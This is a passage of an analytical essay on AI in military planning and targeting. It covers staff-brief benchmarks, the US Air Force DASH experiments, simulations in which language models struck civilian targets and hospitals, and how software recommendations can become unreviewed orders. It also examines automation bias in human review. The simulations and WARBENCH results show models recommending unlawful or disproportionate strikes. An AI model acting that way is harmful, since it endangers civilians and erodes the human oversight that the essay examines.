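The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of sixteen models, the pass rate was 58 percent for points that one document stated outright, 49 percent for points that drew on several documents and 33 percent for points that a planner had to infer. The models were good at carrying constraints forward (72 percent) and poor at identifying what the commander still needed to know (31 percent).

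Of the points the models missed, about 60 percent were absent entirely, and fewer than 2 percent involved an incorrect or unsupported statement. In one omission, the crisis documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners". The phrase would not look wrong to a reader, but a staff could not plan from it. The briefs also contained an average of about four mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, at 3.1 per brief, but four other models covered more of the required points.

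A content filter also cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for one crisis and four of its five briefs for another. A headquarters that relied on the model would have had no analysis.

Scale AI, one of the companies behind Thunderforge, ran this test, and a language model graded the briefs. On a sample of items, its grades matched the majority of four trained planners 78 percent of the time. The planners agreed only moderately with each other. The test has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether a real staff would score above 62 percent.

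Developers can combine the three methods. A language model might turn a commander's order into a list of tasks, optimisation might assign units to those tasks, and a simulation might test the resulting plan. But if the language model leaves the ford out of its list, the later steps will not add it.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force compared planning software with people in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It ran three of them in 2025.

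In DASH 2, held that summer in Las Vegas, six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. This is the same problem as the patrol problem, but with aircraft and missiles. The developers first watched crews do the job without AI. The Air Force then compared crews using the tools with crews working without them.

Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times as fast per plan. Comparing only the total times gives a factor of 120. The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave a third figure, "16-fold faster", which Collins (2026) repeats in *How the US Air Force Is Building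 AI Into Battle Management*. He may have measured something different, such as the time a crew needed with the tool's help, but this is unclear from the published accounts.

Accounts of the plans' quality differ as well. The Air Force's own article, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". But Claude told reporters that some of the software's plans were not completely viable. He gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud, which can block its sensor. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* calls such errors "hallucinations", but they look more like the patrol in the open field, because the software left out a factor that mattered. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which gave developers too little time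 to build in checks.

Both accounts could be true, since people make bad plans too. Knowing that software is as accurate as people means little without the human error rate, which Henley does not give. Henley writes that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of those 300 would be faulty. No commander will read 300 plans, so the few ranked highest matter far more than the total number. Collins says the tools ranked their solutions based on the situation and the commander's intent, but she reports no test of the ranking.

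DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the US, Canada and Britain. It required more complete plans, which might include a bomber's route, its refuelling and the suppression of air defences. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, to unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent for people. People took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than one.

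This comparison is weaker evidence for the software than it appears, partly because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. A fair test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Choosing the best result also favors tools that got lucky. If seven tools all had a true rate of 80 percent and evaluators graded 30 plans from each, the top tool would typically score nearly 90 percent. Henley gives no scores for the other tools.

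Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the winning company's developers had prepared by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance for the software (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). The software's time of less than a minute does not appear to include this work.

The operators were doing unfamiliar work. Most had trained for air operations, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers gave them unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and deliberately put them under pressure. The contest was fairer because the scenario and data were also new to the software, as Breaking Defense points out, and because both sides received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, according to Ohlund. The 48 percent figure still comes from people working under stress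 on unfamiliar tasks, so it does not show that half of the Air Force's ordinary plans fail.

The Air Force judged the plans itself, so the 97 percent is the share that its own evaluators considered viable. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains what counted as viable, how many plans the evaluators graded or whether they knew which ones came from software. There was also no live enemy to respond to the plans, so some of those rated viable might have failed against an opponent who moved a missile battery overnight.

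DASH 3 also did not fully test the weather problem from DASH 2. The simulation could not model weather properly, so the organisers themselves announced effects such as a closed airfield.

Speed in this task may also matter less than it seems, because generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can carry out. If the other 12 steps took five hours in total, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one minute would shorten the process by about 6 percent. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

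Unlike the best software, people under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That is one person's impression, but the results support using the plans that way more than they support replacing a planning staff with software.

Later experiments have added little to these figures. After a larger trial in May 2026, Ohlund said that early data again showed faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) describes another DASH, which the Air Force held in July 2026. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenarios and set problems with no perfect answer. The article gives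 no figures for speed or viability.

### Legal and moral risk

A tactically sound plan can still be unlawful. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage.

Drinkall tested how language models choose targets by running 90 simulations of a crisis, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each, one model controlled six unnamed countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of those actions were strikes, five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. The scenario stayed the same except for its setting, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

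| Result | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About 67% | About 33% | About 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Every model attacked civilian targets in some simulations. The choice of model affected the results more than the region did, although Gemini and LLaMA chose more dual-use strikes in some regions than in others. Dual-use strikes can be lawful, but each needs a careful judgement about civilian harm.

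Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, based on three past attacks of the same kind. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that behaves well on a single test question may therefore behave worse as a crisis develops.

The models avoided civilian targets most of the time. If every country used all its actions, a simulation contained 252 actions, and choosing at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. LLaMA averaged 3.47, which is far fewer but would still be unacceptable from a staff officer.

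Drinkall cautions that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison, and his models played national leaders rather than advising a commander. Newer models have since replaced all three, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with them.

The closest newer test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and measured how often their recommendations complied with the law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 92 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85 percent. The lowest score was 31 percent. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent.

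These scores are not directly comparable with Drinkall's, because WARBENCH grades separate recommendations instead of following a crisis over many turns. The grading is also open to question because, although military lawyers wrote the criteria, the three language models that applied them were among the nine being tested.

Li and colleagues found that models which identified more of the legal limits in a scenario also broke fewer of them. They conclude that most violations occurred because a model missed a limit, rather than because it identified the limit and broke it anyway. These violations resemble the omissions in MA-Bench. Refusal rates were a poor guide to lawful behaviour. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 percent, yet Claude complied with the legal limits more often.

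The worst results came from the three models small enough to run on a laptop, the kind a unit might use near the front when its radio link fails. They complied in 31 to 39 percent of cases, and some recommended strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have legal protection. Compressing the models to save memory made them worse. The compliance rate of Llama 3.2, the weakest, fell from 31 to 7.5 percent, and the model still took an average of 17 seconds to answer.

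## How a recommendation becomes an order

A plan that software ranks first takes effect only when someone with authority issues it as an order. Software can gradually take over this step without anyone formally deciding to hand over authority. A headquarters might start with software that suggests plans, later let it write the orders, and finally let it send routine orders without approval because the officer who had been approving them never changed one.

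### Five steps from advice to command

Back at the river, suppose the software works out at 10:00 that the ford is unguarded and that a platoon from the reserve company should go there. That plan could become an order in five ways:

| What the software does | Who can stop the order | How long they have | What a good log would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests guarding the ford | The commander, who has to write any order herself | As long as the enemy allows | The suggestion and any order that followed |
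| Drafts an order for approval | The commander or an officer she has authorised | No fixed limit | The draft, every change and the approver's name |
| Offers one preselected option with a button to confirm it | The officer at the screen | No fixed limit, though the layout invites a quick answer | The time of confirmation and the options the officer never saw |
| Sends the order unless stopped | A supervisor who notices the countdown | The countdown, perhaps five minutes | Any veto, and whether anyone opened the order |
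| Sends the order and reports afterwards | Nobody beforehand, though a supervisor may still cancel it | Until the platoon acts | The order, the reasons for it and the time of the report |

If the software only suggests, drafts or preselects an order, no order goes out until the officer acts. If it sends orders automatically unless the officer vetoes them, a platoon may march to a ford because the officer was on the phone and didn't veto the order in time. The log would show no veto, just as it would if the officer had read the order and agreed with it.

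The difference between requiring approval for each order and sending it unless someone stops it matters most when a headquarters is busy. Suppose the software produces an order every two minutes and an officer needs three minutes to check one. In an hour the officer can check 20 of the 30 orders. If every order needs approval, the other ten wait, and the newest will go out about half an hour late. Everyone in the headquarters will notice that delay. If the software instead sends each order after five minutes unless stopped, those ten go out unread, and perhaps nobody will notice.

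A veto also depends on a working link between the supervisor and the software. If jamming cuts that link during the countdown, software designed to send the order unless stopped will send it, and the supervisor will find out only afterward. Designers can make the software wait whenever the link fails, but then an enemy can delay the unit's orders by jamming the link.

Records help only if they contain the right details and someone reads them. Ukraine keeps records of drone operations in Mission Control, a system inside Delta used for planning and reporting. Military Times' *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (2026) reports that crews enter the type of drone, the launch site, the route and the task, but it does not mention an entry for who approved a strike. RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026) puts the total at more than three million strike missions. An investigator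 who spent one minute on each would need more than 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years.

The same data feeds a ranking in which drone units earn points for verified kills, and the best performers get priority for new equipment. A unit that is short of drones therefore has a good reason to go after whatever earns points, so software can influence what soldiers do without sending them an order.

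### Systems in which a person approves

Agent Network, a project of the Pentagon (now called the Department of War), is closest to software that makes suggestions. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the department's launch statement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The statement also says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* dates the launch to June 2026 and also describes target selection as a human task. The launch statement promises rigorous testing but contains no results, so it is good evidence of the Pentagon's intentions but not of how commanders use the options.

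The US Army has described a similar division of work in its Ivy Sting exercises. AI models review sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander decides whether to order a fire mission (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*).

During African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco with 30 partner nations, staff at an operations centre in Agadir used the Maven Smart System while troops trained hundreds of miles away. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (2026) that one decision took three minutes and "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it.

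That would make the process 40 to 60 times as fast. But the claim covers one decision in an exercise and rests on one officer's estimate of how long the old process might have taken. CBS News reports no timed comparison, and it is unclear how much of the three minutes the approving officer spent examining the target.

If the claim is right, it also weakens one argument for removing human approval. The whole process took three minutes with a person approving, so removing that person could save at most three minutes. Nearly all of the two or three hours must have been spent on other work, probably collecting information and passing it between offices.

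In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, an article for the defence publication Janes, Rozouvan (2026) reports Palantir's description of how elements of its software can be automated so that, once a person approves a target, the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet.

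A Palantir representative also gave the example of sending a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, a military data link. The pilot would only have to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot can decline this one preselected option, but if the first approver mistook a tractor for a launcher, the pilot may have little more than the same coordinates and label to help catch the mistake.

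Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence work, told Rozouvan that a human remains in the loop and that the military can choose how far to automate targeting, within legal bounds. Two armies could therefore use the same product with different levels of automation, and one army could change the level from day to day. The trials and the demonstration are evidence that the connections can work. Palantir's account of an automated strike "that works" is a vendor's description of its own product and doesn't establish how often any army uses it this way.

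### Orders to machines

Scout AI, a US start-up, has shown software directing a whole attack after one human instruction. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes the demonstration, which took place at a closed site in California:

1. Someone entered a command into the company's system, Fury Orchestrator.
2. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) planned the mission.
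3. It delegated parts of the mission to models about a tenth that size, which ran on a ground vehicle and several drones.
4. Those models sent their own commands to the machines' driving and flight controls.
5. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them found an unarmed truck and blew it up.

No person intervened after the attack began. The software sent and carried out its own orders, all of which went to machines. The account is second-hand, since Jacobs relies on reporting by Wired. The target was a truck on a test site, which didn't hide or shoot back. Scout AI expected the system to need at least another year of development before deployment.

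Ukraine uses a less dramatic version at the front. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for a group of cargo drones and keeps them from colliding. The drones fly there without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The ministry credits the technology with helping one battalion double its cargo deliveries within a month, though more drones or better weather could also have contributed.

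A drone executes its commands, but a soldier may see something the software missed and object. Success with drones is therefore weak evidence that software could safely direct a platoon. It is better evidence that armies will accept unreviewed commands when they go to machines carrying ammunition or food.

### Orders to soldiers

The best-known software that allocates work to human crews is Ukraine's GIS Arta. Artillery units mark themselves as available, as Uber drivers do. Users select a target on a map, the software highlights the batteries within range, and an algorithm assigns the fire mission based on the target's type, position and range. It can assign a mortar team to fire on troops in the open and an artillery unit to fire on a vehicle. The process can take as little as 30 to 45 seconds, according to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against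 Russia* (2023).

Kim, in *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, relays a 2022 report in The Times that the software chooses the weapon after a person has confirmed the target. Neither account makes clear whether an officer approves the assignment before the gun crew receives it, or whether the crew may decline. If the crew can turn it down, as an Uber driver can turn down a trip, the assignment is a request. If a commander has told the crew to fire whatever missions appear on the tablet, it is an order, and perhaps one that no officer has reviewed.

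Speed alone doesn't show whether a person made the decision, because an officer who has been watching the same drone video could approve a mission in five seconds. Another account of Ukrainian practice, ICDS's *Russia's War in Ukraine*, describes coordinates going to command centres, which send strike orders to combat units. An artillery chief quoted in the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *“Prometheus” brings firepower* (2026) says that Prometheus, a newer artillery system, "enables commanders to better assess the real situation", which suggests that commanders still make the decisions.

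*Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) gives the clearest description of unreviewed orders to soldiers. The US Army introduced AFATDS in the 1990s. It matches targets to guns, rockets and aircraft and generates an "order to fire" for the chosen units. In the paper's example, a report of an enemy missile arrives at a corps headquarters. The software checks the list of priority targets, picks a weapon and finds that its flight path would cross an air corridor. An amber warning appears, and the operator presses "OK" to ask the staff who coordinate with the air force. They approve or deny the request by clicking on a handshake icon. If they approve, the mission goes digitally to the firing unit.

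Hughes then writes that the process could run without operator intervention at the corps cell, and that the designers had planned it this way. Boutelle and Filak (1996), in *AFATDS*, confirm that commanders could either approve each mission or let missions that met set criteria go forward "without human intervention". Boutelle was the system's project manager, so he was well placed to know what it could do but also had strong reason to praise it.

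This fits the definition of an unreviewed order if nobody else examines the mission before it reaches the guns. It is unclear from the accounts whether anyone does. "Forward" could mean to another headquarters, and the staff who coordinate with the air force might still have to approve a missile that crosses an air corridor. The U.S. Army's *Global fires coordination provides multiple strike options for the commander* reports that a later version of the software still allowed users to "set intervention points", so the choice between central approval and automatic forwarding apparently remained.

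With automatic forwarding, the commander makes her judgement when she approves a rule, before the software produces any particular order. Suppose that on Monday she allows the software to send a fire mission against any launcher within 20 km that is more than 500 metres from the hospital. On Tuesday the hospital moves into a school, but the rule still uses its old location. On Wednesday the software sends a mission against a launcher beside the school without anyone examining the order, because the mission meets every condition she set.

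There appears to be no documented combat case in which software sent soldiers a binding order that nobody had reviewed. Public accounts do describe a US system designed to allow this and a Ukrainian one whose approval step is unclear. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the available accounts mostly cover US and Ukrainian artillery, and armies rarely publish their message logs. There could be cases involving Israeli, Chinese or Russian systems, or in air defence, where crews have very little time to decide.

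The evidence for the main systems is uneven:

| System | Role of the person | Who or what receives the result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | Chooses among options | Commanders | Official launch statement, no published results |
| Maven at African Lion 2026 | Approves the target and orders the strike | Artillery unit | Reporters attended the exercise, but the speed is one officer's estimate |
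| Palantir's automated targeting | Approves once, and a pilot may confirm | Weapon or pilot | Vendor's account of trials and a demonstration |
| GIS Arta | Selects the target; later approval unclear | Artillery crews | Wartime use, but second-hand accounts of how it works |
| AFATDS | Approves each mission or sets criteria in advance | Firing units | Detailed accounts of the design, no documented unreviewed order in combat |
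| Ukrainian cargo drones | Marks the area and takes over near the end | Machines | Ministry's account of use at the front |
| Scout AI | Enters one command | Machines | Company demonstration, reported second-hand |

### What pushes authority towards software

Speed matters most when the target is about to leave. In counterfire, artillery tries to hit enemy guns or launchers that have just revealed their position by firing. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), written by an artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, gives the example of a target 50 km away, which a rocket takes about a minute to reach. Validating the detection, checking the airspace, approving the mission and sending it take another one to two minutes at best. If the enemy drives off three minutes after firing, one more minute of delay can waste the rocket.

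Saving time is a reason to automate, but not a reason to remove the human approval in particular. If the airspace check takes 60 seconds and the approval takes 20, automating half of the airspace check would save more time than removing the approving officer. The US military is working on that check with an AI system called ASTARTE, which tracks who is using the airspace and warns units of conflicts.

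Lost communications create a different pressure, because an approval process is useless if nobody can reach the approver. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants the US military to organise AI agents under human commanders and to build trust by watching how the agents perform when cut off. He runs dozens of agents in his basement that try to buy underpriced computer hardware before scalpers do, and they keep working within his intent when he is unreachable. His experience is some evidence that agents can follow a general aim, but very little evidence about fire missions, because a bad purchase only costs him money.

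Staff shortages also make a recommendation more likely to become an order. The Lieber Institute repeats a claim that a unit of about 20 people using Maven in an exercise matched the efficiency of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If both cells handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller one was responsible for about a hundred times as many.

The US Army's goal of 1,500 targets a day in Europe would strain any such cell. At five minutes a target, checking them all would take 125 hours of work a day, which would require 16 officers on eight-hour shifts. At one minute a target, four officers would be enough. A headquarters with only four can attack fewer targets, check each one for less time or let some through unchecked. Developers also present smaller crews as a benefit. The company behind KRIP-A, a Ukrainian artillery fire-control system, plans more automation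 partly to reduce the number of people needed, according to *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026).

Adding drones has a similar effect on a single operator. Suppose the operator has to fly each cargo drone manually for the last four minutes of its flight. The drones then have to arrive at least four minutes apart. Ten drones take 40 minutes of the operator's time. Twenty take 80, and some will run low on battery while they wait. The unit can train a second operator, but letting the software finish the delivery is cheaper.

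Finally, commanders fear that an opponent will delegate first. General Dagvin Anderson, the head of US Africa Command, told CBS News that he found the idea of AI taking over lethal responsibilities "ghoulish". He still considered it foolish not to adopt the technology, "because our adversaries will". Commanders can act on this fear without proof that the adversary has delegated anything, so two armies may both remove human approval because each expects the other to do so.

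David Petraeus, a retired US general and former CIA director, makes the strongest version of this argument. He and Isaac Flanagan argued in Foreign Affairs that the side that insists on human approval before every move will lose, according to Kurir's *Bivši šef CIA otkrio šta nas čeka 2030*. They reason that formations of machines will one day coordinate faster than humans can react. They also want decisions about life and death to remain essentially human, especially in democracies. Their prediction about who will lose concerns formations that do not yet exist, and it applies more to a drone attack than to a division's plan for the next day.

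On the Forecast2050 podcast, Petraeus predicted AI staff officers and the beginnings of "autonomous systems of autonomous systems" within about four years. According to Webtekno's summary, AI networks could direct sensors and weapons with little or no human supervision by 2030. Mondo's *Jezivo upozorenje bivšeg šefa CIA*, which dates the podcast to 8 October, stresses that this is his forecast and does not confirm that armies will widely use the technology by then.

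He gave more detail at a conference in India. In remarks reported by NDTV, he said an AI agent would watch the air picture, decide to launch an interceptor drone at an incoming drone, and leave the interceptor to complete the attack. He described the human as "on the loop". According to NDTV Profit's *Nobel Laureate-Level AI Model By December?* (2026), he also said that warfare is not yet truly autonomous, but expected agents to move from monitoring and reporting to "directing action". In his example, the agent directs a machine. An AI staff officer that directs action could just as easily send orders to soldiers, though he did not say this explicitly.

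### What holds it back

Some approvals are slow because armies want them to be thorough. A shell fired at an enemy gun may cross the path of a friendly helicopter, so the people planning the fire mission have to consult those who control the airspace. The Lieber Institute calls validation and these airspace checks essential for safety, even though they are the main limits on the speed of counterfire. The radar that detects a launch shows only where the weapon was fired from, not whether the launcher is still there or what is next to it. An officer who waits for a drone to look may find that there is a school near the launch site.

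Commanders also have to answer for the result. A US officer at African Lion, who asked CBS News not to name him, welcomed computers as aids but said he "would never be comfortable delegating the decision that I hold as an officer". Nichols, who wants agents to do far more, also argues that the commander has to own every authority and risk, because a person put in a position becomes answerable for it and an agent does not. Commanders have a strong reason to keep the approval step, since they could lose their careers over an order they never saw.

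Senior US officials say the same in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, as Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports. His promise covers decisions to shoot, but doesn't clearly cover an order that sends a platoon to a ford, which could get soldiers killed even if their own side never fires.

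Distrust of the software is also reasonable, because its abilities are uneven. Nichols cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who has seen a sergeant handle a difficult river crossing can usually trust him to post a sentry, but would have to test an AI agent on both the hard task and the easy one.

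## What human review catches and what it misses

Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decision on a strike protects people only if those humans can tell when the software is wrong. Suppose software labels a tractor in a farmyard as a rocket launcher and recommends hitting it. The reviewing officer needs time to examine the image herself instead of relying on the label. She also needs evidence from outside the software, such as a new image from another angle, because rereading the same file will not reveal a mistake in it. She must be able to recognise a tractor from above and know what the software does not check. She must also be free to refuse, even if the attack is due to begin in an hour and her commander is waiting for the target list.

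Human review can fail to stop a mistaken strike if the reviewer lacks any one of time, expertise, a clear image or the freedom to refuse. An expert with a whole afternoon may still approve the strike if she sees only a blurred crop of the original image. A reviewer who recognises in two seconds that the target is a tractor may still approve it if officers get into trouble for refusing.

### Seconds or minutes for each target

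In March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* repeats the figure from the news site The Register. An earlier claim, that a 20-person cell using Maven matched one of more than 2,000 people, comes from the US 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, according to CSIS.

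If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Workload for 20 reviewers | Time for each recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour, two reviewers for each | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour, one reviewer for each | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 a day, each person works eight hours | About 10 minutes |
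| 1,000 a day, all 20 posts staffed around the clock | About 29 minutes |

These are illustrations, because the two figures come from different settings and the real number of reviewers is unknown. Whitworth described what the software can produce, which may be far more than any headquarters asks for. In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which is closer to the daily rate in the table. We still cannot tell from that count how long anyone spent on a target, because staff prepared target lists before the war began.

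In 72 seconds, a reviewer can confirm that a picture contains a vehicle, but can do little else. Opening just five of Maven's many sources for 15 seconds each would take 75 seconds, longer than the time available for each target.

Faster software does not have to shorten human review. According to CSIS, which cites Katrina Manson's book, an unnamed official at Whitworth's agency said that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had added a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, the process is 50 times as fast. A cell that once had an hour for each target could then attack 50 times as many, with 72 seconds for each, or attack the same number and spend the saved time checking them.

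Some material may reach commanders before anyone has checked it. Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending combatant commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with "no human hands" involved in that template or its distribution. This was a plan, and the agency may not have carried it out. If it did, the commander or a member of the command's staff would be the first person who could notice a mistake.

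### How many errors get through

If 3 percent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 70 percent of the 30 errors let 9 through, while reviewers who catch 20 percent let 24 through. These percentages are hypothetical, not measurements of Maven, but they show that the same software, with the same error rate, can lead to almost three times as many wrong strikes when the review is poor.

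More accurate software can also make its reviewers less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. If an upgrade cut the software's errors from 30 to 10, but reviewers relaxed and caught 20 percent of them instead of 70, 8 errors would still get through, compared with 9 before the upgrade.

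Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If they refuse 5 percent of the 970 correct ones, they make about 49 mistaken refusals, alongside the 21 errors that careful reviewers stop. About 70 percent of their refusals would then be mistaken. A commander who looked only at that figure might tell the reviewers to refuse less often, even though they were preventing 21 wrong strikes.

### Experiments on trust in software

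Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as the recommendation to strike the tractor. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, as could happen with the unguarded ford.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

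People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. If the same pattern holds in a headquarters, a one-day introduction to a new system could make some reviewers less careful.

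The answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent or less so. A supplier's briefing could therefore influence how closely officers check a system, whatever its real error rate.

Members of the public with nothing at stake may behave differently from soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. Kahn and Horowitz later tested that assumption with Samotin, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025 they gave the same experiment to cadets on a compulsory international relations course. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it, for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier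 survey.

The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust better matched the quality of the advice. The opposite result was also plausible, because officers expect to fight at high speed and may know little about how AI works, which could make them rely on it. But they also learn to make decisions with serious consequences and know that they may one day use such systems in combat, which could make them more careful.

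The finding is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The public respondents were mostly not American, and they had answered at least two years earlier, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots. The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, whereas a targeting officer may be six hours into a night shift. The experiment is good evidence that people differ in how they use advice, but weaker evidence about how a tired staff behaves in a war.

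### Excessive distrust and the pull towards action

Rejecting a system's correct advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Researchers call such distrust algorithm aversion.

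The US Army's Patriot missile system had the opposite problem in 2003, when its automated tracking and identification failed in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a mixture of human and machine failures, including an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. Telling crews to doubt the software more might have helped in the Patriot cases, but it could not have saved the passengers on Flight 655, so reviewers need to know when to doubt it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Army and Navy air defence accidents alongside failures involving Tesla cars and Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and concludes that training, design and procedures can all reduce automation bias.

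Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, whose work Project Ploughshares cites, argue that people also have an action bias, a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. A recommendation to strike gives a reviewer something to do, and refusing it can feel like a failure to contribute.

However, Kahn and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were the same. That should make a cautious officer more willing to refuse. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on what the headquarters rewards. Ukraine's points system for drone units, for example, rewards verified kills but not a strike that a unit wisely called off. The action bias is therefore a reasonable concern, but its size among targeting staff is unknown.

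### The 20-second reviews reported in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel has used two decision support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to Project Ploughshares, press reports said officers approved some of these targets in as little as 20 seconds and in practice confirmed only that the person was male.

A check that only confirms the target is male would catch few errors. If 30 of 1,000 names were wrong and 27 of those belonged to men, it would catch only three of the errors. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve 180 an hour, but for nearly all of them the review would add nothing beyond a signature.

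The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024. It denied using AI to identify people as militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also call the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing other 2024 reporting, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that human commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

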